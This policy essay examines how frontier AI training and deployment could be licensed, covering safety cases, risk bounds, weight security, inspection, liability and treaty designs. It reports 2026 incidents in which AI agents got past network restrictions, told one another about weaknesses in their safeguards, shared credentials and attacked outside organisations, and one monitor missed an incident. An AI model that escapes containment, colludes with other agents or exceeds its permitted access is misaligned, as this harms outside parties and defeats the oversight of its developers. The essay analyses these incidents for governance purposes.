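In a safety case, the developer argues that the system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such cases, but that debate about using them for frontier AI has barely begun. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. Three claims could support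 it: the model can't reach the internet, monitors will notice if it does, and staff can stop it quickly. The developer would have to provide evidence for each.

Companies can already write safety cases, but some of the premises are hard to establish. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company as writing, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The assumption about stopping the run also failed. *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, in The Straits Times, reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work and it took more than two hours to halt the run by hand.

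An authority could have found this safety case convincing, but it would have learned more by making the company rehearse an emergency stop. Still, a written case has one clear advantage over an audit, which is that when something goes wrong, everyone can see which claim was false and which other permissions depended on it.

### What a numerical bound rests on

For RT-2, the tier for systems with two strong properties, the Future of Life Institute wants a quantitative assessment that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level. It cites nuclear power, where it says American plants need an approved study showing an annual meltdown risk below one in a million. But staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an objective for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor per year, a hundred times the institute's figure (NRC, 1997). According to a later NRC memorandum, the commission's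 policy is that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Another NRC document concludes that such figures are too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

Engineers calculate the frequency of core damage by listing the sequences of failures that could cause it and adding them up:

F = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how many times a year the first fault in a sequence occurs, and pᵢ is the chance that every safeguard against it then fails. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, and the core is damaged if both backup generators then fail. If each fails one time in 50, independently, the frequency is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-5 a year, well within the objective. But if bad fuel disables both generators one time in 100, that sequence alone contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10^-4 a year, five times the objective, and an analysis that overlooks bad fuel will leave this out.

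NRC (1999) tells analysts to consider three kinds of uncertainty: in the numbers, in the model that combines them, and in whether the list of sequences is complete. All three uncertainties are much greater for a frontier model. Anthropic's list, for example, was incomplete because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. Safeguards against a capable model also don't fail independently. OpenAI's agents told one another about the weaknesses they found, so when one agent got past a safeguard, another failure became more likely.

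Testing can't easily supply the missing numbers. To show with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below p per task, a developer needs about 3/p tasks in which it never occurs. If users give a model a million tasks a day and the authority wants the annual chance of a catastrophe to be below one in 10,000, the limit per task is about 2.7 × 10^-13. The developer would need 1.1 × 10^13 tests without a catastrophe, which would take 30,000 years at a million a day. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, and Anthropic calls constructing representative alignment tests an open research problem.

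Expert judgement could fill the gap, but the NRC applies its goals to the mean of the estimates, and one high estimate can dominate a mean. If nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in 100. A numerical bound is more realistic for a narrow claim, such as how often a filter misses known kinds of dangerous request. For the whole system, an authority would do better to use the number to find weak points and compare designs, as the NRC does, than to use it as a pass mark.

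### Formal proof

A formal proof would remove uncertainty, but only about properties that someone can define mathematically. A proof that a system will never resist being turned off would first require a definition of resistance in terms of the program's inputs, outputs and internal states. There is no accepted way to write such a definition for a network of 400 billion parameters that acts through a web browser.

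The Future of Life Institute suggests that AI systems might write ordinary code that does what a neural network has learned to do, together with a proof that the code meets its specification. The authority would then certify the code, and developers would deploy it instead of the network. The institute says this may soon be possible, so a licence couldn't rely on it today. For now, developers could more plausibly prove properties of the software around a model, for instance that a gateway forwards no message without a valid permission. But such a proof wouldn't help if someone misconfigured the system and left another route open, as happened in Anthropic's evaluations.

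### Security for the weights

RAND ranks security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identified 38 distinct methods of attack. RAND suggests that security could one day match each model's assessed risk, with strict measures by default for potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. That default suits a model in training. The last column of the table, which is not RAND's, shows one plausible way to match the security levels to licensing tiers.

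| Level | Attackers it should stop | Plausible place in a licensing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Models below the registration tier |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Registration tier |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Lower licence tier |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Upper licence tier, from the start of training |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | Models whose theft could lead to catastrophe |

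The large size of frontier models makes them easier to protect from theft. At two bytes per parameter, the example company's model takes up 800 gigabytes. If the company limits traffic out of the data centre to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than nine days to copy it.

The highest security levels may be out of reach for now. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* treats SL5 as a goal that needs a national effort, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company's preparedness must improve "quickly and dramatically" in several areas, including security. An authority that required SL5 immediately would probably stop the work it meant to license. It could require SL4 now and set a date for SL5, though a state could steal the weights in the meantime.

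Good security for weights also leaves two gaps. The first is that thieves may take the methods instead. A short conversation can be enough to pass a method on, so RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five security levels for methods. The second is that RAND's levels for weights address theft, copying and mimicry, whereas in the 2026 incidents the models reached outward from environments meant to contain them, so a licence would need a separate condition on containment.

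### How closely to inspect

Inspection can range from a yearly review of documents, through visits and access to logs, to monitoring throughout a run. The OpenAI case gives some idea of how often inspectors would need to look. The first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, 45 days before an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. A quarterly inspection on a random date would have had about an even chance of falling in that period, while monthly inspections would have been certain to. Inspectors might still have missed the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. By OpenAI's account, one team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how serious it was. An inspector with a right to question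 staff could have connected the two.

Self-inspection looks weaker still. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Its second covered roughly 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. No inspectorate could read that many by hand, but automated review can also fail. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's written reasoning. Inspectors should therefore check actions and network records as well, with people reading a random sample.

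Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and permission to talk to staff about confidential matters. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. In an upper tier, the authority would have a standing right to this access, before anything went wrong.

### Liability as a tiered duty

Liability can also rise with the tier. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes classifying the creation and operation of highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers would face strict liability, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of those responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence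 or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

If this rule applied to the 2026 incidents, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had been careless. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked could sue either Anthropic or the firm that built the evaluations, without first establishing which of them had caused the misconfiguration. The rule covers training as well as operation, so it would also apply to models that are never released.

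Safe harbours would return a developer from strict liability to ordinary liability, which in the United States usually depends on fault. They cover systems that are weak (below expert level at their intended tasks), narrow (limited to a fixed set of tasks) or passive (barely able to act without a person, even after modest changes). They also cover systems that are provably safe or have negligible expected harm. To claim a safe harbour, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. Because a system would qualify by being weak, narrow or passive, strict liability would in effect begin at RT-3.

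Another safe harbour, for models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, fits the tiers badly. If governments set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for inference, the example model could have all three properties and need approval for training, yet still be exempt from strict liability. For larger models, the arrangement gives developers a financial reason to produce evidence of safety, but it works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $20 billion that caused $500 billion in damage could pay only 4% of it, so a licence might also require insurance, though no payment could make up for a catastrophe that left few people to compensate.

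### The life of a licence

Suppose the example company applies to carry out its 48-week run. Belfield expects such an application to include the model's likely capabilities and risks, the company's security, and its testing plans. Developers settle the size of a run only a few weeks beforehand, so the authority could examine security, staff and stopping procedures earlier, under a standing licence for the developer. It would then have much less to review when the details of the run arrived.

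The approval would set conditions on the site, the maximum compute, the dates of checkpoint tests, the security level and who may use the model. If a checkpoint performed unexpectedly well, the run would move provisionally to a higher tier with stricter conditions. The approval would cover only training. To let its engineers use the finished model, the company would apply again with test results, and that second permission might last a year. Renewal should require new evidence, because attackers and testers get better at drawing dangerous abilities out of the same model.

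After an escape, the authority would suspend the run. Security duties would have to continue, since someone could still steal the half-trained model. OpenAI's response in September resembled a suspension. It stopped the affected run, decided not to resume training that model, and paused work involving tool use on its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and done further testing. Under a licence, someone outside the company would decide whether the company had met those conditions.

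The company would need a right to a fast appeal, because leaving ten thousand chips idle costs about $480,000 a day at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A safety suspension should stay in force during the appeal, or the run could finish before the hearing. If the authority permanently withdrew the licence, it would also have to order the company to delete the weights or keep them under guard.

### When nobody can supply the proof

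Belfield argues that a training run should not go ahead if regulators can't be assured that the risks are low enough. Developers could fairly object that an authority shouldn't demand proof that nobody can yet give, since that would turn a licensing law into a ban that no legislature had voted for. But Belfield seems right about irreversible harms, because the public would suffer from a mistake and a developer's inability to prove its system safe doesn't reduce the risk.

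Refusing a license is fair only if the authority has stated in advance what evidence would be enough. If the law requires formal proof that a large neural network is safe, no application can succeed, and legislators should defend the rule as a ban. Nuclear regulation shows that an authority can license dangerous technology without proof of a numerical bound on risk, by relying on engineering rules, inspections and experience with earlier reactors. AI regulators have far less experience to draw on, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

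Separate permissions for training and release make the problem smaller. An authority that lacks the evidence to approve a model's release may still have enough to let the developer train it in isolation and study it, which would produce some of the missing evidence. This stops working once a model might be able to defeat its containment. The developer would then need convincing evidence before training began, and the authority would have to refuse permission if there was none.

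## Whether the highest tier should be banned, reserved or open to licence

If no developer can supply the proof a licence requires, a treaty could close the highest tier to everyone in advance. It could instead reserve the tier for one international project, or keep it open to any applicant who meets a published standard.

A ban on the highest tier can be temporary, but somebody still has to judge the evidence of safety before it is lifted. Aguirre's RT-4 stays prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. MIRI's treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban both civilian and military work above a compute threshold. An international agency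 could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that "they", apparently the agency, could safely build AI at and beyond human level. Read literally, this would remove the limit for everyone once the agency proved that it could do the work safely itself.

A treaty can also combine all three approaches. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for a treaty with separate protocols, suggests licensing higher-risk AI, confining very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory, and prohibiting extreme-risk AI until sufficient safety measures exist.

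### Three designs for a single project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that only one laboratory be allowed to train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. States, perhaps led by the United States and China, would found the laboratory by treaty, and any country could join. It would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection. MAGIC would choose researchers for their expertise, check them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and try to recruit from many countries. Researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left couldn't take similar jobs elsewhere.

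MAGIC would start at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable models that it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that MAGIC also regulate companies working just below its threshold, or certify their regulators, and maintain an emergency system for halting AI development, with regular drills.

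*A Narrow Path* includes a similar body called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. GUARD would be a joint project on how to keep AI under human control. It belongs to the plan's second phase, so it would start work with a ban meant to last 20 years already in effect. Letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions might win over the industry, but it would also give GUARD a commercial reason to release models early.

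Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more specific about money and votes, though its author presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The proposed project is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation for satellite communications. Its founders would be the United States, four close intelligence allies and four countries essential to making chips.

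| | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Member states | Shareholders, with the United States holding 52% |
| Control | Member states, with voting rules left open | Votes in proportion to shares, with a two-thirds majority for major decisions |
| Staff | Vetted researchers from many countries | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Location | One isolated site | Data centres across the founding countries, half of them in the United States |
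| Results | Shared among all members, starting with narrow scientific tools | Profits for shareholders; some profit and restricted access for non-members that obey the rules |
| Outside work | Illegal above the threshold | Needs the project's approval above 10^27 FLOP |

The two projects would also move at different speeds. MAGIC would hold capability steady until it had proof of safety. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would allow it to pause later. The note accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

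Forethought's tier is only partly reserved. A member could train its own model above 10^27 FLOP, subject to checks that the model couldn't automate much AI research, but it would need the project's approval, so the project would decide whether its own competitors could start.

### The case for reserving the tier

The argument for reserving the highest tier for a single project is that a company has a reason to cut its tests short when it expects a rival to overtake it. Miotti observed in 2023 that company safety policies even let a firm abandon its commitments if it thought a competitor was creating too much risk. If only one project may do the work, it can pause for months without being overtaken.

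Reserving the highest tier for a single project ends the race only if no one else can work at that tier. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and concedes that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. In that case, a race between blocs would replace the race between companies. A joint project without a ban on outside work wouldn't help either. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes how countries other than the United States and China could pool chips and researchers to build frontier models, which would add a competitor.

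A single project is also easier to watch. Inspectors could live at the one site, and keeping the laboratory off the internet would close the route that OpenAI's agents used to reach outside systems. But the site would be a prime target for spies, and secrets may be harder to keep with more governments involved. Hausenloy and colleagues also allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would lose some of the advantage of a single project.

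The last premise is that sharing the results would persuade other countries not to start their own projects. A new medicine or scientific method is easy to pass on, so MAGIC could give it to every member. But the most useful results may be the most dangerous to share. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, and a country that had given up its own programme would have to trust that any delay was for safety.

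Ending competition is the strongest of these reasons, because close inspection and shared benefits do not require a monopoly. Inspectors could be stationed at a few licensed companies, and governments could tax those companies and share the money.

### A dangerous run in safer hands

In *Global Governance of High Risk AI*, Llerena (2024) writes that if a rogue AGI threatens humanity's existence, it doesn't matter which state or laboratory creates it first. That also counts against an international laboratory. Miotti rejects the companies' policies partly because the safeguards they would need don't exist, but those safeguards don't exist for MAGIC either.

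The objection makes it hard for the treaty's drafters to decide where to set the cap. If they set it low enough that work just above it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own defence or medical projects and will ask why only one laboratory may. If they set it where catastrophe becomes possible, the laboratory shouldn't exceed it either.

Defenders of reservation can reply that part of the danger comes from the conditions in which a model is developed. An isolated laboratory with no launch date is less likely to have its model stolen or to release it in a hurry, and it is freer to stop work. This reply is strong for a model that is dangerous mainly because somebody might steal or misuse it, but weak for one that might escape its containment. MAGIC would also need the exemption to train a model like GPT-4, even just to study it, because GPT-4 was well above the proposed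 cap.

The best version of a reserved tier therefore has a ceiling. Bilge's draft treaty has one, and the framework convention's separate class for extreme risk would have a similar effect. MAGIC has no fixed ceiling, so its safety depends on the laboratory and its member governments choosing to stop.

### Who would control the project

A project with the only highly capable AI would have great power over every country outside it, and whoever controlled the project would have power over the other members. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues more broadly that controls on development give a few people full access to the models while everyone else gets a narrow service, and that the effects may be impossible to undo.

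Under Forethought's design, if the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

The voting rules are less reassuring, because the draft treaty text could let the United States decide alone when to deploy a model. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, without votes. If they bought all 23%, and votes counted only as a share of the other 77%, the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the vote, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision such as deployment. The main proposal also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits this condition. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the American majority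 would be enough to approve one, within a safety policy that members had agreed by two-thirds.

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* relies more on outside checks. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute in a few secure facilities, while states would have collective off-switches and could intervene alone in extreme cases. These checks would make the organisation harder to capture, but they would also let a state that lost an argument over the results threaten to shut down everyone's work.

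All these protections could weaken over time. Forethought's treaty is an interim arrangement, and its members would agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If they waited until AGI existed, whoever controlled the project would negotiate from a far stronger position than at the start.

### The case for an open tier

Opening the highest tier to licence would directly reward safety research. If the authority approved only projects with convincing evidence of safety, the first company to produce that evidence could train a model that its rivals couldn't. Under a ban, the same evidence would give the company no advantage until the treaty changed, and under reservation it would mostly help the joint project.

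The prospect of a licence also gives companies a reason to obey the rules. A company that can never get permission may hide its work or move it to a country outside the treaty, while one that hopes for approval would risk losing that chance by cheating. Llerena expects common standards to spread safe practices because each developer would know that its competitors were likely to comply. Licensing several teams might also speed up safety research, since a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a centralised laboratory, as Hausenloy and colleagues admit.

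Development could be slow even if the highest tier were open to licence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown", agreed between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly, so that the transition might take about a decade instead of a year. This would reduce racing without creating a monopoly, but governments would have to verify how quickly every licensed company was advancing, which is harder than checking that nobody has exceeded a fixed limit.

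### What a licence would legitimise

Opponents of an open tier fear that a licence would lend respectability to work that nobody can make safe. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* calls for an international prohibition on the grounds that there is no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. If that is right, every licence in this tier would give false assurance. Investors would take a licence as a sign that the work could continue, and after a disaster the company could tell a court that officials had approved its plans. Miotti quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared "responsible scaling", a name for the companies' voluntary policies, to "clean coal".

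The argument is much weaker if the authority refuses unsafe projects, since a refusal with published reasons would warn investors away. But large investments make refusal difficult. According to Forethought, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. A company seeking approval for such a run would already have built data centres and signed power contracts, and its government might be counting on the jobs and taxes.

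Officials have shielded industry from regulation when much less was at stake. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI authority could require approval before construction, when a refusal would waste less money. But a company could get around this by building a data centre for lower-tier work and later applying to use the same chips for a more dangerous run.

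A reserved tier has a similar problem. Governments would have funded the project, and in Forethought's design the states voting on deployment would share the profits. MAGIC would enforce the global cap, gather the evidence for its own safety and run the emergency stop. To refuse its own project, MAGIC would have to admit a failure, whereas an outside regulator can refuse a company without doing so.

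### What the choice depends on

Whether to open the highest tier to licence depends partly on how likely anyone is to produce real evidence of safety. Suppose an authority receives 100 applications, approves 90% of the safe projects and, through error or pressure, also approves 20% of the unsafe ones. If half the projects are safe, it licenses 45 safe projects and 10 unsafe ones. If only ten are safe, it licenses 9 safe projects and 18 unsafe ones, so two-thirds of its licences go to unsafe projects even though its officials are just as competent. Someone who thinks proof of safety is far away should therefore be wary of an open tier, even with a fairly good authority.

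The value of a single project depends on how much risk a race adds. If five licensed companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). A joint project with a 5% chance would be safer than the five companies together, though more dangerous than any one of them. If racing doubled each company's chance to 4%, the combined chance would rise to 18.5%. But if all five used the same methods and were prone to the same failure, the combined chance could stay close to that of one company, and the joint project would lose much of its advantage.

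An authority that could reliably refuse unsafe projects would change the first calculation. If it wrongly approved only 2% of them, it would license about two of the 90 instead of 18. That might be acceptable if a country could repair the harm, but not if one unsafe project could permanently take control away from people. In that case, a ban is the better choice until the evidence improves.

The evidence so far favours banning the highest tier. OpenAI's safety case failed in September 2026, so convincing proof that a much stronger system is safe is probably not close. Reservation makes more sense for the tier just below, where the main danger is theft or misuse, and open licences make sense where developers can already supply good evidence of safety. The treaty should state what evidence would end the ban and give the decision to people who would neither build the system nor profit from it.

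## Who would issue the licences

Every tier below a ban needs somebody to approve or refuse applications. That could be an international agency, a national regulator applying common standards, a national regulator whose country holds an international certificate, or a private examiner under public supervision.

Suppose the example company applies six weeks before it wants to start its 48-week run. The application describes its training methods, security and safety case. The company also supplies its country's defence ministry, and the government regards it as a national champion. In week 24, a checkpoint completes the simulated attack on a corporate network, and somebody has to decide whether the run may continue.

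### An international agency that licenses companies

OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority for superintelligence in May 2023. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes their view that it should cover any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. According to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict deployment. A licence would add to these oversight powers a rule that no company may start until the authority agrees, as in the middle band of MIRI's treaty, where American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run.

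Secrecy is the worst problem for this arrangement. The example company would have to show its methods to examiners from countries with competing companies. The file could also reveal what the defence ministry uses the model for. The government would probably make the company withhold that part, and the agency would then have to refuse the application or approve a run it didn't fully understand. A few vetted examiners could read the file on the company's premises and report only their conclusions, but they would still remember what they read.

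The agency would have little reason to favour the company, but another member state might have reason to obstruct it. If the United States and China each had a veto, and each independently blocked one safe application in ten out of rivalry, 19% of safe applications would fail (1 − 0.9^2). But without a veto, both countries might refuse to join. Decisions could also be slow. If the agency stopped the run in week 24 and spent two weeks consulting its members, the idle chips would cost about $6.7 million at the earlier rate of $480,000 a day. A better rule would let the agency's director impose stricter security at once and consult members afterwards.

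The best argument for direct international licensing is that it gives a say to the people who bear the risk. If a training run could cause a catastrophe in every country, approval from the one government that expects to profit from it would do little to reassure the others. This argument is strong for the few runs just below the threshold for a ban, where a delay of some months may be worth accepting, but much weaker for ordinary licence applications.

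### National regulators with common standards

A national regulator could handle the same file faster and with less risk of a leak. Its staff can hold security clearances, and it could have inspected the company's premises long before the application arrived. In week 24, it could impose the upper tier's conditions the same day. No foreign government could veto the run, but a great power could reject the common standards or later stop applying them.

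The weakness is favouritism, because a standard such as "a convincing safety case" can be read generously. Governments also openly write preferences into licensing rules. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports, it exempted companies headquartered in the United States. The stated aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres, so the exemption may have a security reason. Favouritism is hard to prove because a government can nearly always offer such a reason.

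Scholefield and colleagues would add an outside check. Their network of safety institutes would test models and oversee audits of a developer's information security and governance. The network could pause the run in week 24 even if the company's own institute let it continue. A treaty would have to settle how many institutes must agree to a pause, since a single institute could act for a rival company and a unanimity requirement would give the company's own institute back its veto.

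These institutes are better suited to a power to pause than a power to license. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK institute's statement that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. An evaluation can give a reason to stop, but the company's government may dispute even that, for example because a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. The institutes would have to agree on such tests well in advance, because a trial would take too long to arrange during a pause.

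The network also covers only its members. In 2024 Belfield listed ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members. China was not among them, so a pause ordered by the network would not have bound a Chinese developer.

A national regulator can usually enter premises, fine a company and ask a court to enforce an order, whereas an international agency would have to persuade each state to give it those powers. The practical problem is ensuring that the national regulator applies the rules honestly.

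### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, meaning the regulatory systems of states, rather than license firms or projects. The example company would still apply to its national regulator. The IAIO would check whether the country's oversight met the international minimum, and would not normally need to see the company's file.

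Proposals for international AI licensing draw on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well states enforce them, while each state licenses its own airlines and pilots. States agree on shipping rules through the International Maritime Organization. The country where a ship is registered certifies that the ship meets them, and other countries can inspect it in their ports. The Financial Action Task Force reviews national controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks more cautious about doing business there.

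Certification would matter because states would make trade depend on it. Suppose the national regulator approves the example run without reading the safety case, and the IAIO withdraws the country's certificate. Other states would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. The company could lose its foreign customers, and a carmaker that had used the model to design brakes might be unable to export its cars. Certified states could also stop sending specialised chips to the country. Industries that don't train models would therefore have a reason to press for a stricter regulator.

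Trade sanctions tend to weaken because each state would rather let others bear the cost. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest eventually requiring states to write the import and export restrictions into their own laws to be certified. A state that kept trading with the offender would then risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the sanction.

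The size of the threat depends on who has joined. If a country exports $40 billion of AI-dependent goods a year, losing the certificate puts $4 billion at risk if certified states buy 10% of them, and $28 billion if they buy 70%. The scheme would therefore be weakest at first, and Trager and colleagues accept that it may have to start with a small group. It would also be weak against a country whose models and chips the members couldn't do without.

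Customs officers would also have trouble, because an engineer can get advice from a foreign model through a web browser and the finished product will show no trace of it. Restrictions on the models themselves, cloud services and chips would be much easier to enforce than restrictions on everything that people make with them.

Certification keeps most of the secrecy and speed advantages of national licensing. The national regulator reads the file and can act immediately in week 24. States with leading companies can design their own agencies to protect industrial secrets, and states without inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them. Trager and colleagues warn that governments might still try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain a laboratory's technology.

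They leave out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. This protects the most sensitive secrets but leaves a large gap. If the defence ministry took over the example run, the same model on the same chips would fall outside the scheme. They reply that private companies do most frontier development, that serious risks will probably appear there first, and that civilian rules can serve as a trial for military ones. These are good reasons to begin with companies, but they don't make a military model safer.

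Certification would be slow to catch favouritism. If the IAIO reviewed a country every three years, and three companies there each carried out two large runs a year, a lax regulator could approve 18 runs between reviews. The IAIO could shorten the delay by checking a random sample of past decisions and reviewing a country after any serious incident. It would also need to see the rules it was certifying, and some governments may resist showing them. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models.

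A great power would have no formal veto over its own certificate unless the treaty gave it one. This is an advantage over the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block action. But withdrawing a large economy's certificate over one bad licence would be so drastic that the IAIO might never do it. Smaller penalties would be more credible. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, has a milder list for countries that are working to correct their faults.

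Trager and colleagues propose starting with a global summit and agreeing on the structure of the regime within six months of it. The board would include states with frontier developers, states without them, and people from technical and civil society groups.

### An agency backed by chips

Belfield's International AI Agency would also monitor national regulators, but he would back it with access to chips instead of a ban on goods. The agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and it would also develop safeguards and check that states comply. Belfield would build it gradually from the network of safety institutes. The institutes would start by evaluating frontier models, and governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres.

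A separate Secure Chips Agreement would follow the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States would first give every advanced chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry. They would then track each change of owner, carry out random audits and add controls to the chips. Finally, they would ban chip sales to uncertified countries. If the example company's regulator lost its certification, the company might be able to finish its current training run, but it couldn't buy the chips for a larger one.

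Chips are far easier to trace than advice from a model, and few companies make them. Belfield notes that each item under the international controls on nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, more than at many steps of the AI supply chain. A country shut out of the chip market could still rent computing power abroad, so a similar proposal in Lawfare adds controls on cloud computing. Both rules would put less pressure on a state with its own chip industry, which is a harder problem. The United States would face the least pressure, and China would face less as its chip industry improved.

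Belfield expects these institutions to take years or even decades to build, which is a serious drawback if frontier models improve as fast as they did in 2026. The early stages would still be useful by themselves, since a chip registry would help any of the arrangements find undeclared training runs.

### Private examiners under public supervision

Governments could also leave the technical decision to accredited auditors or an industry body. The heads of two AI companies proposed versions of this in the summer of 2026, but both proposals dealt with the release of models, so the example company could still start its training run without asking anyone.

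In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded watchdog that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, and most of the money would come from industry. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Companies would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, so passing would be a licence for release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis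 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis says he would like the body to be operating before the end of the year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government would have the final say and could block a model's deployment. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the government could also withdraw a model already in use. Amodei compares this to the regulation of aircraft. However, a power to block a release is weaker than a licence if a company may proceed when the government doesn't respond.

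Auditors who depend on companies for their income have a reason to be lenient. Letting a company try one auditor after another also raises the chance of a wrong approval. If five accredited auditors would each wrongly approve one unsafe model in ten, and their errors were independent, an unsafe model submitted to them in turn would have a 41% chance of approval (1 − 0.9^5). The public authority should therefore choose the auditor and see every refusal. The authority might still protect a national champion, and Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

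Auditors may later take jobs with a rival of the company they audited, and take what they have learned with them. Contracts can limit this, but military information must be handled by people with security clearance. The body Hassabis proposes would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests related to national security.

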